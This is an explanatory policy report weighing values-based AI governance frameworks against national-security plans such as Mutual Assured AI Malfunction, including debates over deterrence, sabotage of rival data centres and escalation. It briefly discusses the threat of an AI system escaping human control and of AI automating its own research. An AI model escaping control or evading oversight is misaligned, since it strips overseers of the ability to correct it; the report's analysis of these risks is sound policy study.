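# Combining common-good AI governance with national-security strategy for advanced AI

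## What are the two kinds of plan, and what would combining them mean?

Plans for governing advanced artificial intelligence (AI) fall into two broad kinds. Values-based frameworks start from goods that their supporters believe belong to everyone, such as human dignity, rights and the common good, and propose shared rules for all states and companies. National-security strategies start from rivalry between states and aim to deter adversaries, keep key technology from them, and build national strength.

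In 2025 Ted Peters, a Lutheran theologian in Berkeley, California, claimed that the two kinds of plan belong together. Peters's essay for the interfaith group AI and Faith, *Does Superintelligence Scare You?*, discusses the security plan in *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025). Peters paired that plan with a "planetary" vision of the common good, in which states would agree on international guardrails before a disaster. Peters described this vision as "still complementary" to the strategy, not a "simple alternative" to it.

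Peters makes the claim in two sentences just before the essay's conclusion, and supports it only by citing his own book. A few paragraphs earlier, the essay introduces the same planetary ideal by asking what "the progressive alternative" to deterrence might be, which leaves it not quite clear whether cooperation is meant to replace the strategy or accompany it. These gaps are forgivable in a short piece for general readers, but a government could act on the claim. It would then build an arsenal of cyberweapons while negotiating shared rules, expecting each effort to help the other, when one may wreck the other if Peters is wrong.

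### Whose common good?

In this report, the common good means the conditions that let all people and communities flourish, rather than the sum of private or national interests. Hussain and Kohn (2024) define it more exactly in their Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, *The Common Good*, as the facilities that members of a community provide to all members because they owe one another care for certain interests they have in common. Roads, courts and clean air are examples.

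Under this definition, the common good depends on the relationship between people. A family home is part of a family's common good because the family bond obliges its members to look after it together. A utilitarian, by contrast, adds up everyone's pleasures and pains and picks the act with the best total, whoever the people are. The common good also differs from what economists call a public good, which is something that nobody can be shut out of and that one person can enjoy without leaving less for others. Support for universities can belong to the common good without meeting both of those conditions.

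Hussain and Kohn also include national defence in their list of examples. A government that protects its citizens from hostile AI serves their common good in an ordinary sense. The two kinds of plan therefore differ in how large a community they aim to serve, rather than in one being about ethics and the other about security. Hussain and Kohn describe a bond among members of one political community, while Peters's term "planetary" extends it to people who share no government or citizenship. Catholic social teaching, on which Peters draws, has broadened in a similar way. According to an article in the journal Oikonomia, its early documents seem to assume that the community is the nation-state, while later ones consider a wider community.

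Anyone who wants a global community has to say what relationship joins a farmer in Iowa to an engineer in Shenzhen, and what they owe each other because of it. That relationship could plausibly be exposure to the same danger. But critics already doubt that the members of a single modern society share one conception of the common good, and the doubt would be even greater for the whole world. Some theorists have retreated to treating the common good as an ideal that people keep arguing about.

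### Superintelligence, deterrence and the security dilemma

How much combining the plans matters depends on what one expects superintelligence, AI that far exceeds humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, to do. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens et al., 2025) sorts expert opinion into three camps. The dominance camp expects the first state or company with superintelligence to gain a "decisive strategic advantage", meaning enough superiority to neutralize every opponent's defences easily. The extinction camp expects humans to lose control of superintelligence, and then to die out or permanently lose their say over the future. The third camp expects AI to replace people in much of their work without overturning the military or economic order.

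If that last group is right, there is no winning move for rivals to deter, and ordinary law and trade policy can probably handle most of the problems. If the danger is dominance, each state has a strong reason to stop the others, and the security plan looks urgent. If the danger is extinction, a state that lost control of its own system would perish with everyone else, so it is in both the national interest and the planetary common good that nobody build the system until someone knows how to control it.

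Deterrence means preventing an act by threatening a response that makes it not worth doing. In *Understanding Deterrence*, the strategist Michael Mazarr distinguishes deterrence by punishment, which threatens retaliation (a burglar alarm that brings the police), from deterrence by denial, which makes the attempt unlikely to succeed (a steel door). Mazarr also argues that success depends on the would-be aggressor's motives and on clarity about what the defender wants to prevent, as well as on the local balance of forces. Even deterrence therefore needs some limited cooperation, because rivals have to understand each other's warnings. Hendrycks and colleagues propose a version for AI called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, in which states expect rivals to sabotage any bid for AI dominance.

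The standard worry about any such plan is the security dilemma, a term the political scientist John Herz introduced in *Idealist Internationalism and the Security Dilemma* (1950). Herz described groups that live side by side with no higher authority over them. Each has to worry about attack, so it gathers power to protect itself. That makes the others less secure, and they prepare for the worst in turn. This can happen even if no group wants war. According to the Quincy Institute's *Does Anyone Still Understand the 'Security Dilemma'?* (2022), the spiral leaves neither side better off than before.

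For example, one state might build a huge, heavily guarded data centre to defend its networks against AI hackers. Its rival cannot tell whether the first state will also use the machines to train an AI attacker, so it builds its own data centre and writes software that could cripple the first one. The first state discovers the software and moves its machines underground.

Deterrence does not have to feed this spiral. *Against racing to AGI* (2025), a paper on the race towards artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most of the tasks humans do), treats deterrence and cooperation together as promising strategies because mutual deterrence slows both sides' AI development, while a race speeds it up. The paper also warns that if AI projects became very hard to hack or otherwise sabotage, the only threat left would be a missile strike, and a peace that rests on that threat alone would be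 dangerously unstable.

### Realism, idealism and Carr

The two kinds of plan reflect an old debate about international politics between realism and idealism, also called liberalism. Realists think states act mainly on power and survival because no authority stands above them. Idealists emphasize shared norms, common interests and cooperation.

*Political Realism in International Relations* (Korab-Karpowicz, 2026) traces the debate back to Thucydides, the historian of the war between Athens and Sparta. In 416 BC, Athenian envoys told the small island of Melos to surrender or be destroyed, and refused to discuss justice. The Melians trusted in justice, the gods and their Spartan allies, and Athens destroyed them. Athens then overreached in Sicily and lost the war. Korab-Karpowicz reads Thucydides as siding with neither party, because the Melians relied on hope when they should have calculated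 their chances, and the Athenians dismissed the argument that considerations of justice are useful to everyone in the long run.

Realists differ considerably in how much weight they give ethics. Hans Morgenthau, the most influential realist after the Second World War, thought that moral principles apply to states, but only after statesmen have adapted them to the circumstances and weighed the consequences. A realist like him can accept a security plan that includes values, but one who thinks justice doesn't apply between states can accept values in the plan only if they don't affect what it does.

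The British historian and former diplomat E. H. Carr made the classic case that each outlook needs the other in *The Twenty Years' Crisis* (1939). The chapter *Utopia and Reality* distinguishes utopians, who contemplate what should be and ignore what was and is, from realists, who deduce what should be from what was and is. Carr mostly criticized the utopians of the time, the supporters of the League of Nations. He argued that talk of universal interests usually serves the dominant powers, who preach peace because the existing order suits them. A Chinese official could easily raise that objection to an American proposal for global AI rules, or an American official to a Chinese one.

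But Carr also wrote, in *The Limitations of Realism*, that consistent realism leaves out four things political thinking needs: a goal, an emotional appeal, a right to judge conduct as good or bad, and a reason to act. A pure realist can explain how to keep a rival from winning, but not what winning would be for. Carr's conclusion, reprinted in the National Interest article *E.H. Carr*, calls for "elements of both utopia and reality". He argues that after demolishing the current utopia we must build a new one, which will also fall to realist criticism one day.

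Critics have found this unstable. Korab-Karpowicz objects that Carr first denied that any values are universal and then admitted that people need some principles in common. He adds that Carr's reasoning led in practice to the appeasement of Nazi Germany. *E. H. Carr and Alfred Zimmern* (Rood, 2025) examines a narrower complaint made at the time by Zimmern, an Oxford professor and one of the book's targets. Zimmern accepted three-quarters of Carr's attack on President Woodrow Wilson's idealism but rejected the rest, the idea that international relations have no standard for moral judgement.

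Zimmern was right to single that out. If there is no such standard, an appeal to the common good is only one more move in the contest, and a security strategy has nothing to combine with. Carr's argument also supports Peters less than it first seems to. It supports the view that politics needs both ingredients, but Carr expected them to keep undermining each other and never quite reach a stable balance. That is far from saying that any particular pair of plans will fit together.

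### Four ways of combining the plans

"Combining" can mean at least four things. The names for them here (separation, constraint, sequence and integration) are the report's own.

Under separation, each plan governs its own domain. In AI law, the usual way to do this is a national-security exemption, which excludes a state's security or defence activities from the rules. This works as long as the domains stay apart, but with AI they may not, because the same model can tutor schoolchildren and search a foreign power grid for weaknesses.

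Under constraint, a state pursues its security strategy but rules out some actions. For instance, it might prepare to sabotage a rival's AI project while ruling out any attack that would cut the power to a hospital. A state gives up the most by keeping these limits when it thinks it is losing, and realists say world politics has no authority that could enforce them.

In a sequence, deterrence comes first and gives cooperation time to develop. Hendrycks and colleagues lean this way, hoping that their strategy will later lead to détente (an easing of hostility), multilateral supervision and negotiated sharing of AI's benefits. The security plan therefore already includes something like Peters's ideal as its last stage, though that stage may never be reached.

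Integration puts both kinds of plan into one agreement. An AI treaty of this kind would give each member a share of the benefits, require inspections and set penalties for cheating. The threat of punishment would then come from shared rules instead of one state's strategy, which is attractive. But this also looks like the hardest arrangement to reach, because rivals would have to agree on the benefits, inspections and penalties together.

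### Three senses of "in tension"

People who say that the two plans are in tension may have quite different problems in mind, and the remedies differ too.

The plans may contradict each other in principle, so that nobody could follow both. For example, a rule that every country must have equal access to the most advanced AI chips contradicts a policy of denying those chips to an adversary. Goodwill and money can't resolve such a conflict. One of the plans has to change, perhaps by promising access to the benefits of AI instead of the hardware.

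Or the two kinds of plan may compete for the same resources and attention. A foreign ministry with a dozen people who understand AI can assign them to export controls or to treaty negotiations. A president can use political capital to expand cyber command or to get an agreement through the legislature. This conflict is a matter of degree, and hiring more people eases it.

The conflict over trust is less obvious. PolicyEd's *Deterrence By Denial* explains that deterrence does not rely on trust or on the hope that an adversary is good-natured, which makes it very attractive between enemies. Cooperation usually needs either a little trust or good verification, meaning ways to check that the other parties are keeping the agreement. Preparations for deterrence can damage both. If an AI treaty required each state to declare its large data centres to inspectors, while each state also expected its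 rivals to sabotage threatening AI projects, the inspectors' list would also be a list of targets. Every government would then have a reason to leave its most important site off the list. Commitments made for cooperation can also weaken deterrence. A threat deters only if the adversary believes it, and a government that has loudly sworn off harmful uses of AI may find that nobody believes its threats.

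### Why compatible plans may still not help each other

Two plans are compatible if a state can carry out both, but compatible plans can still undermine each other. For example, a person can take a sleeping pill and drink strong coffee on the same evening, but will get little benefit from either.

"Complementary" ought to mean more than this. Economists call two things complements when having one raises the value of adding the other. Write V for how well the world fares under a given policy. The plans are complements if

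V(both) − V(security strategy alone) > V(shared rules alone) − V(neither).

The left side is what shared rules add when deterrence is already in place, and the right side is what they add without it. Suppose shared rules alone would cut the risk of a catastrophe by ten percentage points. If they would cut it by fifteen with deterrence in place, the plans are complements. If they would cut it by only four, each plan makes the other less effective, though a state can still adopt both and might be wise to. Nobody can measure V for superintelligence, but the inequality shows that a defender of complementarity has to argue for a mechanism by which one plan makes the other work better. Pointing out that the plans do not contradict each other addresses only one of the three kinds of tension.

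NATO offered such a mechanism in *The Future Tasks of the Alliance* (1967), better known as the Harmel Report. The allied governments declared that military security and détente are "not contradictory but complementary", which is very nearly Peters's claim, but unlike Peters they gave a reason. Adequate military strength would keep the balance of forces, which would create a climate of stability and confidence in which the allies could seek a political settlement with the Soviet bloc. They therefore saw collective defence as necessary for relaxing tensions. The report is a statement of one side's policy, so it doesn't prove that the mechanism worked, but critics can test each step of it separately.

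Applied to AI, the argument works only if threats of sabotage produce calm rather than escalation, governments use the calm to negotiate, and the calm lasts long enough for them to reach an agreement. *Against racing to AGI* casts doubt on the last condition because it finds it implausible that deterrence would permanently halt AI progress rather than slow it. If the threats held for three years and the negotiations needed ten, for example, deterrence would end before governments reached an agreement.

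## What does a national-security strategy for superintelligence propose?

*Superintelligence Strategy*, the plan that Peters paired with the planetary common good, came out in March 2025. Its authors are Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, a research group in San Francisco; Eric Schmidt, who once ran Google; and Alexandr Wang, who then headed Scale AI, which prepared training data for AI companies. The plan addresses three dangers: a state that uses AI to gain military dominance, terrorists who use it to make weapons, and an AI system that escapes human control.

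### Three pillars and three rejected plans

*Superintelligence Strategy* proposes a combination of deterrence, nonproliferation and competitiveness. Deterrence, in the form of mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), is directed at other great powers. Nonproliferation aims to keep dangerous AI away from terrorists and rogue states, much as governments already restrict uranium and nerve agents. The paper calls for officials to know where the most powerful AI chips are, companies to guard their model weights (the files of numbers that make up a trained AI, which a thief could copy), and developers to build in safeguards against misuse. Competitiveness concerns national strength more generally. For instance, a large share of the world's advanced chips comes from Taiwan, so the paper urges the United States to make more of them at home in case a war over the island cuts off the supply.

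Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* describes competitiveness as ensuring that others don't reach superintelligence first. Competitiveness would then conflict with deterrence, because under MAIM rivals would sabotage the project of a state that tried to be first. On a more charitable reading, a state should be strong enough never to fall far behind, but should not take the last step to superintelligence itself.

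Hendrycks and colleagues prefer this package to three other plans. One is a hands-off approach with no restrictions on developers, chips or models, which would leave dangerous capabilities open to anybody. Another is a voluntary moratorium, in which states stop once AI passes some danger threshold. Hendrycks and colleagues find a moratorium implausible because armed forces want the capabilities that would trigger it, and because nobody could check that a rival had stopped.

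Hendrycks and colleagues also reject a bid for monopoly, in which one country races to build superintelligence before any other. This idea had official support in Washington. In 2024, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission recommended to Congress "a Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI (quoted in Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026, *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*). Hendrycks and colleagues reply that China would act before such a project finished.

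### The argument for MAIM

The argument starts with one state building superintelligence. If the state keeps control of the system, it may soon have weapons that nobody can resist, and the authors compare its position to that of the Conquistadors facing the Aztecs. If it loses control, the system may threaten everyone, including the state's own allies. Because both outcomes endanger rivals, they have reason to stop the project without knowing which one is coming.

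States also have the means to sabotage an AI project, according to the paper, because frontier AI needs enormous data centres that are hard to hide or protect. Rather than wait, "states will act to disable threatening AI projects". In this account, the project's leaders expect sabotage and so never make the attempt.

The response would come in steps, which strategists call an escalation ladder. A state begins by spying on the rival's project. It can then move to covert sabotage, open cyberattacks, physical strikes on data centres, and finally threats against targets unrelated to AI. Each step gives the rival a chance to back down before the next one.

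Hendrycks and colleagues think this situation is already forming on its own and would be dangerous if nobody managed it. They recommend that states make the escalation ladder clear to one another, discuss which projects they would attack, build data centres far from cities, and develop ways to inspect each other's facilities. They also advise against hardening AI projects so heavily that rivals would see it as a drastic escalation. This is odd advice for a security plan because it asks a government to deliberately leave one of its most valuable industries partly exposed.

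In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, complain that *Superintelligence Strategy* never makes clear whether MAIM is a prediction or a recommendation. A defender of the plan replied beneath the article that it is both: states can already cripple rival projects and have reasons to do so, and they should preserve this mutual vulnerability as the technology changes.

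### Would a rival's superintelligence be so dangerous?

The case for sabotage assumes that a wide gap in power will open between the leader and everyone else. Wildeford and Delaney doubt that it will. When they wrote, in April 2025, they put China only about six months behind the United States. They also thought that China could probably steal a model it couldn't build, and that a country could protect its nuclear forces well enough to retaliate after an AI-assisted attack. According to Rendall and colleagues, the political scientist James Fearon similarly argues about nuclear forces, in Perry World House and RAND's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), that even superintelligence would struggle to overcome some countermeasures. Delaney adds, in IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, that China would have to fall well behind in capabilities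 for the United States to gain supremacy, and that arriving a week earlier would not be enough.

Hendrycks and Khoja's *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025), a reply to critics, focuses mainly on what it calls an intelligence recursion, in which AI systems carry out AI research entirely by themselves. This could turn a short lead into a long one. If research in the leading country then ran ten times faster, a six-month lead would soon be worth five years of work at the old pace.

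Mazarr instead expects superintelligence to come through many small steps and to reach some fields long before others. Even a brilliant discovery takes time to validate, and a new weapon takes time to manufacture. On this view, no single moment would give one state the chance to dominate the rest.

But deterrence depends on what leaders believe, and they could believe in a sudden leap that never comes or ignore a real one. Rendall and colleagues think policymakers are likely to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction. Mazarr cites reports that Chinese experts see a gradual contest in which applying AI widely matters as much as having the best model. Rendall and colleagues also quote President Trump's slogan "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", which is closer to the strategy's premise. Still, a leader can think the race is hugely important without planning to attack whoever is ahead.

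Hendrycks and Khoja point out that intelligence services and cyber commands already have the job of spying on rivals' technology and preparing to disrupt it. This is a fair answer to the objection that states would be caught unprepared. It is weaker evidence that deterrence would work, because secret preparations don't deter a rival who is unaware of the threat.

### Can rivals see a dangerous project?

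Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Mazarr raised this problem in *Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage* (2025), a critique from RAND, a research institute that often advises the US government. In a passage Mazarr quotes in the later essay, they warn that each side would watch the other "with an intensity verging on paranoia", which they thought could lead to "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

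Jason Ross Arnold describes the difficulties in more detail in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025). Spies can count chips and data centres, but progress also comes from better algorithms, which leave little physical evidence. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that needed far less money and hardware than its American competitors. Senior US officials said it had surprised them.

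Overestimating or underestimating a rival's progress could be disastrous. In one of Arnold's examples, American analysts see China stockpiling advanced chips and conclude that it is pulling ahead, when it is actually preparing a national cloud-computing service. The United States sabotages the project and China retaliates. In the other, American spies miss a powerful new model design, and China reaches superintelligence unopposed. A government that fears the second mistake more than the first will attack on weak evidence. Its rival, knowing this, has a reason to attack even earlier.

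Spying also creates friction, because stealing a lab's plans is still theft, even when the aim is to judge how dangerous they are. Arnold nevertheless considers MAIM a necessary starting point, and wants states to track more indicators and set clear thresholds for action.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that critics wrongly blame MAIM for poor visibility, which is a problem with any race to superintelligence. This is only half convincing. Governments would misread each other under any policy, but misreading does far more harm when the policy is to attack. Hendrycks and Khoja would say that frightened states will attack whatever their official policy is, so it is better to arrange the steps in advance. Much of the disagreement is therefore about whether states would resort to sabotage without a doctrine built around it.

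### Can they agree on where the line lies?

Hendrycks and Khoja propose intelligence recursion as the threshold for disrupting a rival state's AI development. They think disruption is clearly justified if a huge fleet of AIs in that state is designing the next generation without human involvement.

David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has long warned of extinction from AI, thinks this line comes far too late. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) tests the plan against conditions for successful deterrence taken from Mazarr's earlier work. One condition is that nobody can take the forbidden action without visibly crossing the line. But a lab can approach full automation gradually, which Abecassis compares to slicing a salami, and a rival can't easily justify an attack over any single step. A model built for ordinary programming also gets better at AI research,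 and even its developers can't reliably predict how good it will be.

Rendall and colleagues wrote in October 2026 that AI coding agents already play a crucial role in AI engineering, and that AI is arguably beginning to speed up its own development. Suppose AI writes all of a lab's code and proposes every experiment, while a researcher approves the list each morning. American and Chinese officials could honestly disagree about this arrangement, with the American calling it human oversight and the Chinese official calling it a recursion.

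Hendrycks and Khoja respond that in most projections a recursion would take months or years to produce superintelligence, which leaves time to act. They add that a line can be useful without being exact. American generals have suggested that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack could bring a nuclear response, and no rival has tested how destructive it would have to be. Laws also restrain people despite using inexact words such as "reasonable".

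Both comparisons help the critics more than Hendrycks and Khoja acknowledge. When a cyberattack takes down a power grid, everyone can see the outage, but automated research may not produce such a visible event. A vague law works because a court can decide what "reasonable" means when people disagree, and the United States and China have no court that could settle such disagreements between them.

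The plan for how states would get the information they need is also somewhat circular. Hendrycks and colleagues write that the threat of a maiming attack, meaning sabotage of an AI project, gives states "the leverage to demand transparency measures from rivals". Abecassis objects that a state needs that transparency before it can tell when to carry out the threat. A state could instead threaten assets unrelated to AI, but that would closely resemble blackmail. Hendrycks and Khoja imagine a gradual start, with ordinary spying first and international inspection later. This is possible, but it would leave states with the poorest information during the system's most dangerous years.

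### Can they stop it without starting a war?

According to Mazarr, neither the United States nor China could hit the hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. Abecassis doubts that smaller attacks would achieve much. Developers can restart training from a saved copy. Even Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, probably affected only 11% of those it could have reached. In the war games that Abecassis describes, the United States and China regularly sabotaged each other's AI projects, and both slowed down but neither stopped.

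Hendrycks and Khoja are more confident. They argue that the data centres are too large and hot to bury easily, that security at most labs is poor, and that a powerful state could block the supply of the best hardware for months or years. Protecting all of this would take so much effort that a lab would fall behind its competitors. The strength of that argument depends on who runs the project, and *Against racing to AGI* asks how vulnerable a large, well-funded project would be if a state backed it.

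Both sides could be right about delay. Sabotage might set a rival's programme back two years without ending it. Whether that is a success depends on what the two governments do in that time.

A state that is able to attack may still be unwilling to, because its target can threaten to retaliate. Wildeford and Delaney note that the 2018 US nuclear posture review left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. A Chinese leader might well prefer the risk of American domination in a few years to the risk of nuclear war next week. Rendall and colleagues likewise find it hard to imagine China or the United States going to war with a nuclear power over activity that looks harmless, but they don't rule it out. The United States risked nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis, and they think a state would be especially likely to take such a risk if its rival's AI were clearly improving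 itself very quickly.

Rehman and colleagues call the threat of sabotage "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the bid for total power is the act of aggression and that sabotaging it would be self-defence. They expect norms to shift towards this view, as they did for mutual nuclear deterrence, which would have sounded absurd in 1930. Whichever side is right, a government that regards its data centres as normal industry will treat an attack on them as the start of a war, even if the attacker calls it self-defence.

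### Would the expectation of sabotage deter anyone?

RAND researchers object that a state loses its superintelligence programme whether it gives the programme up or carries on until rivals sabotage it. It might as well carry on and hope to avoid sabotage.

The formula for a nuclear first strike in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) shows why this matters. Let π be the chance that the strike destroys the enemy's arsenal, V the value of winning, D the damage from retaliation if the strike fails, and I the cost of acting. The attacker breaks even when πV − (1 − π)D − I = 0, so a strike pays only if the prize is worth more than

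V* = (I + (1 − π)D) / π

If an attempt has a 10% chance of success, a cost of 10 and retaliation damage of 1,000, the prize must be worth more than 9,100 to justify it. Nearly all of that threshold comes from the expected damage from retaliation.

The same formula applies to a bid for superintelligence, where π is the chance that the project survives sabotage. If the saboteurs destroy the project and do nothing else, D is zero and the threshold falls to 100, only ten times the project's cost. Anyone who thinks success would bring world domination would take that risk.

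A state can raise D by threatening more than the project. Abecassis argues that MAIM would probably not work without such threats, but that they would replace deterrence by denial, which tends to be relatively stable, with deterrence by punishment, which carries a much higher risk of uncontrolled escalation. Abecassis acknowledges that leaders are often cautious, and that a near-certain loss of a huge investment might deter some of them even if the odds favoured the gamble.

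Hendrycks and Khoja argue that MAIM shouldn't be judged by the standard of nuclear deterrence, because it relies on stopping a project before it succeeds rather than on retaliating after an attack. It therefore doesn't matter if the victim can't tell who sabotaged the project. They compare MAIM to American action against Iran's nuclear development. They also argue that MAIM can be useful without preventing superintelligence. If rivals make their most severe threats against the riskiest methods, a determined state may choose safer ones, and it will have to spend money on protection that it could have spent on research.

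This makes the plan more believable but less ambitious, because threats that were meant to stop a bid for dominance now only have to slow it and make it safer. The comparison with Iran is also awkward, since Iran had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with, while both the United States and China do. Mazarr goes further and argues that MAIM reverses the logic of the Cold War by making it policy to strike first, when peace had held because neither side could get away with doing so.

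### The security alternatives

Mazarr proposes a strategy called Resilient Equilibrium instead. The United States and China would formally promise not to attack each other's AI progress. The United States would also gather better intelligence, invest enough to avoid falling far behind, and above all make its society and AI industry hard to cripple, partly by hiding, dispersing and defending AI facilities. Frelinger and Mueller (2026) take a similar approach in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*. Their strategy would make the American AI ecosystem resilient enough to avoid disaster however the technology develops, without aiming to win the race or slow it.

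The United States may be moving away from MAIM's mutual vulnerability. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) calls the lack of a clear American posture against theft and sabotage of AI systems a significant gap, and recommends credible commitments to respond with measures such as sanctions. Under that policy, the United States would threaten to punish its rivals for the same sabotage they are expected to carry out under MAIM. A government could condemn sabotage of its own projects while preparing to sabotage those of others, but it would have trouble persuading anyone that it was upholding a shared rule.

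*Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) looks at the fear that would drive a rival to attack. The United States might ease that fear by showing that it would not trample its rivals even if its AI made that easy. It wouldn't have to convince them fully, because slightly more confidence might be enough to keep a rival from starting a preventive war.

These alternatives are less provocative than MAIM, but resilience would make shared rules harder to enforce, because inspectors would struggle to check data centres that a government had hidden and scattered. Hendrycks and Khoja make a strong case that an opaque, heavily hardened race would bring panic.

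### What the strategy offers other countries, and what it needs from them

Hendrycks and colleagues hope that deterrence will be followed by détente and negotiated sharing of AI's benefits. They expect the wealth that AI creates to draw countries towards this outcome, because countries will see more to gain from trade as they grow richer. Their reasons are mostly prudential, and they don't work out what a fair division would be or who would take part in the negotiations. They pay less attention to human values than to law, and propose that legal duties such as reasonable care guide the conduct of AI agents.

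International cooperation has a larger role, mainly as a result of pressure. Hendrycks and Khoja describe MAIM's tools as "the scaffolding for legitimately enforceable agreements" and say that deterrence can push reluctant states into mutually beneficial arrangements. This gives influence to states that can sabotage a data centre. Kenya or Uruguay would be just as exposed to a runaway superintelligence but could not threaten anyone, so the strategy offers them protection only if the great powers happen to provide it.

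Yet the great powers can't make MAIM work by themselves either. Each must know that the others would sabotage a dangerous project, and know that the others know it too. Wildeford and Delaney observed in 2025 that governments did not yet share this understanding. Governments also need to agree roughly on which projects are dangerous, and they need some way to tell a data centre used to train the next superintelligence from one used to answer customers' questions. A state also needs to believe that its rivals will leave it alone if it stops, since otherwise it gains nothing by stopping.

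A government can build cyberweapons alone, but it needs cooperation from others to create any of these conditions. Shared rules could create them by defining the forbidden activity, giving inspectors access and setting up a body to settle disputes about borderline cases. Hendrycks and Khoja accept much of this and think wary rivals would reject a voluntary halt unless somebody could detect and stop violations.

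Abecassis would draw the line much earlier, at the making of advanced chips or the concentration of computing power in data centres. Inspectors can count these far more easily than they can judge how independently an AI does research. But an early limit would delay some of AI's benefits, including for countries that never planned to dominate others. Abecassis therefore suggests studying arrangements that combine threats with credible promises to share the benefits, which would make the question of fair shares part of the security plan from the start.

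## What do values-based frameworks require, and do they cover national security?

The main intergovernmental frameworks on AI provide very little of the inspection and dispute settlement that MAIM would need. Governments wrote them mostly to protect people from harmful uses of ordinary AI systems, such as a hiring program that discriminates against women, and to spread AI's benefits more evenly. Three of the four have no legal force, and the fourth, a treaty, has not yet taken effect.

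### Frameworks without legal force

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly rich democracies, adopted its AI Principles in May 2019. Under the principles, governments and companies should build AI that benefits people and the planet, respects human rights and democratic values, is transparent, works safely, and has someone accountable for it. A 2024 revision added that people should be able to override, repair or safely shut down a system that risks causing undue harm. The principles apply to OECD members and other governments that adopt them. They carry no penalties, so the OECD can only compare what governments do and publish the results. The principles have also influenced binding law. The Council of Europe (2024) notes in its explanatory report on the AI treaty described below that the drafters took their definition of an AI system from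 the OECD.

UNESCO, the UN agency for education, science and culture, adopted its Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence in November 2021. The Recommendation covers more ground than the OECD's principles and is sometimes blunter. It opposes using AI for mass surveillance or social scoring (rating citizens on their behaviour), and holds that people should not hand life-and-death decisions to AI systems. Both rules would matter a great deal to armies and intelligence agencies if they were binding, but they are not. UNESCO helps governments assess how well prepared they are and asks them to report on their progress. The United States was outside UNESCO in 2021, rejoined in 2023, and has announced that it will leave again at the end of 2026.

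UN members adopted the Global Digital Compact in September 2024 to close digital divides, protect rights online and improve the international governance of AI. Its most concrete promises on AI were to create a scientific panel and a regular global dialogue, and both now exist. The General Assembly will review the Compact in the session that opens in September 2027 and may also decide then whether to continue the panel and the dialogue.

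A government that ignores any of these three texts risks little beyond criticism. This makes them easy to join, and such weak enforcement may be the most that a worldwide process can produce for now. In Stokel-Walker's *Can the United Nations Bring the World Together on AI?* (2026), a senior official of the UN's telecommunications agency describes binding global frameworks as essentially unachievable in the current political climate.

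### The Council of Europe treaty

The Council of Europe is a human-rights organization with 46 member states, separate from the European Union. Eleven other states, including the United States, Japan and Israel, joined its negotiations on AI, and the resulting Framework Convention opened for signature in September 2024. The convention requires each party to ensure that AI systems respect human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and to have procedures for assessing and documenting risks (Council of Europe, 2024). People whose rights an AI system significantly affects must be able to learn enough about a decision to contest it, and must have somewhere to complain. Each party must also consider whether to suspend or ban uses it judges incompatible with human rights.

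Governments have a lot of freedom in how they carry out the treaty. The explanatory report notes that the treaty creates no new human rights, and that a party may meet its duties with laws it already has. The treaty binds states rather than companies. A party has to apply it to public authorities and anyone acting on their behalf, but can choose how to deal with the rest of the private sector. Norway has declared that it will apply the treaty's principles to private companies, while Ukraine will take "other appropriate measures". Each party must report to a conference of all the parties within two years of joining, and periodically after that. No international court or inspectorate enforces the treaty.

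The Council of Europe's AI treaty also does not bind anyone yet. In October 2026, the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* listed 21 signatories and one ratification, by the European Union on 15 May. The United States has signed but not ratified, and neither China nor Russia has signed. According to the Council of Europe, the treaty takes effect at least three months after five signatories have ratified it, including at least three of the Council's member states. The EU is not a member state, so its ratification does not count towards those three. Even if four more signatories ratified in December 2026, the treaty would not take effect before April 2027.

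### The Geneva Dialogue

The first UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. More than 3,000 people took part, including delegations from 163 countries and over 60 ministers, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs' Summary finally published*. The United States, which had rejected the initiative the previous September, sent an adviser from the White House science office. Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026) report in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* that the adviser emphasized adoption and economic growth, while the EU's representative warned against a race to the bottom.

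Governments did not negotiate an agreement in Geneva. Under the Dialogue's rules, the two co-chairs, from El Salvador and Estonia, wrote a summary of the discussion. UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* lists the four areas of "emerging convergence" they observed:

- AI holds great promise for development, provided that countries weigh the risks and build their own capacity as well as gaining access.
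- Gaps in computing power, data and skills need sustained investment.
- Human rights, and children in particular, need protection throughout an AI system's life.
- No single government, company or institution can govern AI alone.

A minister would be unlikely to object to any of these. The harder work will come with the second Dialogue, in New York in May 2027, whose co-chairs have to seek "common understandings" among governments on what to prioritize. Chatham House's *Can the UN close the global AI gap?* (2026) recommends building on a proposal from Geneva for a "Dialogue of Dialogues", which would connect existing initiatives through shared terms, comparable risk categories and common ways to report incidents. Chatham House accepts that the arrangement could not impose binding limits on the United States or China.

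Organizations and individuals sent more than 1,500 written submissions to the consultations before the meeting. ITU's *UN Global Dialogue opens with urgent call for safe and inclusive AI* (2026) reports that governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first. Most of the other groups, which included companies, academics and civil society, ranked safety first.

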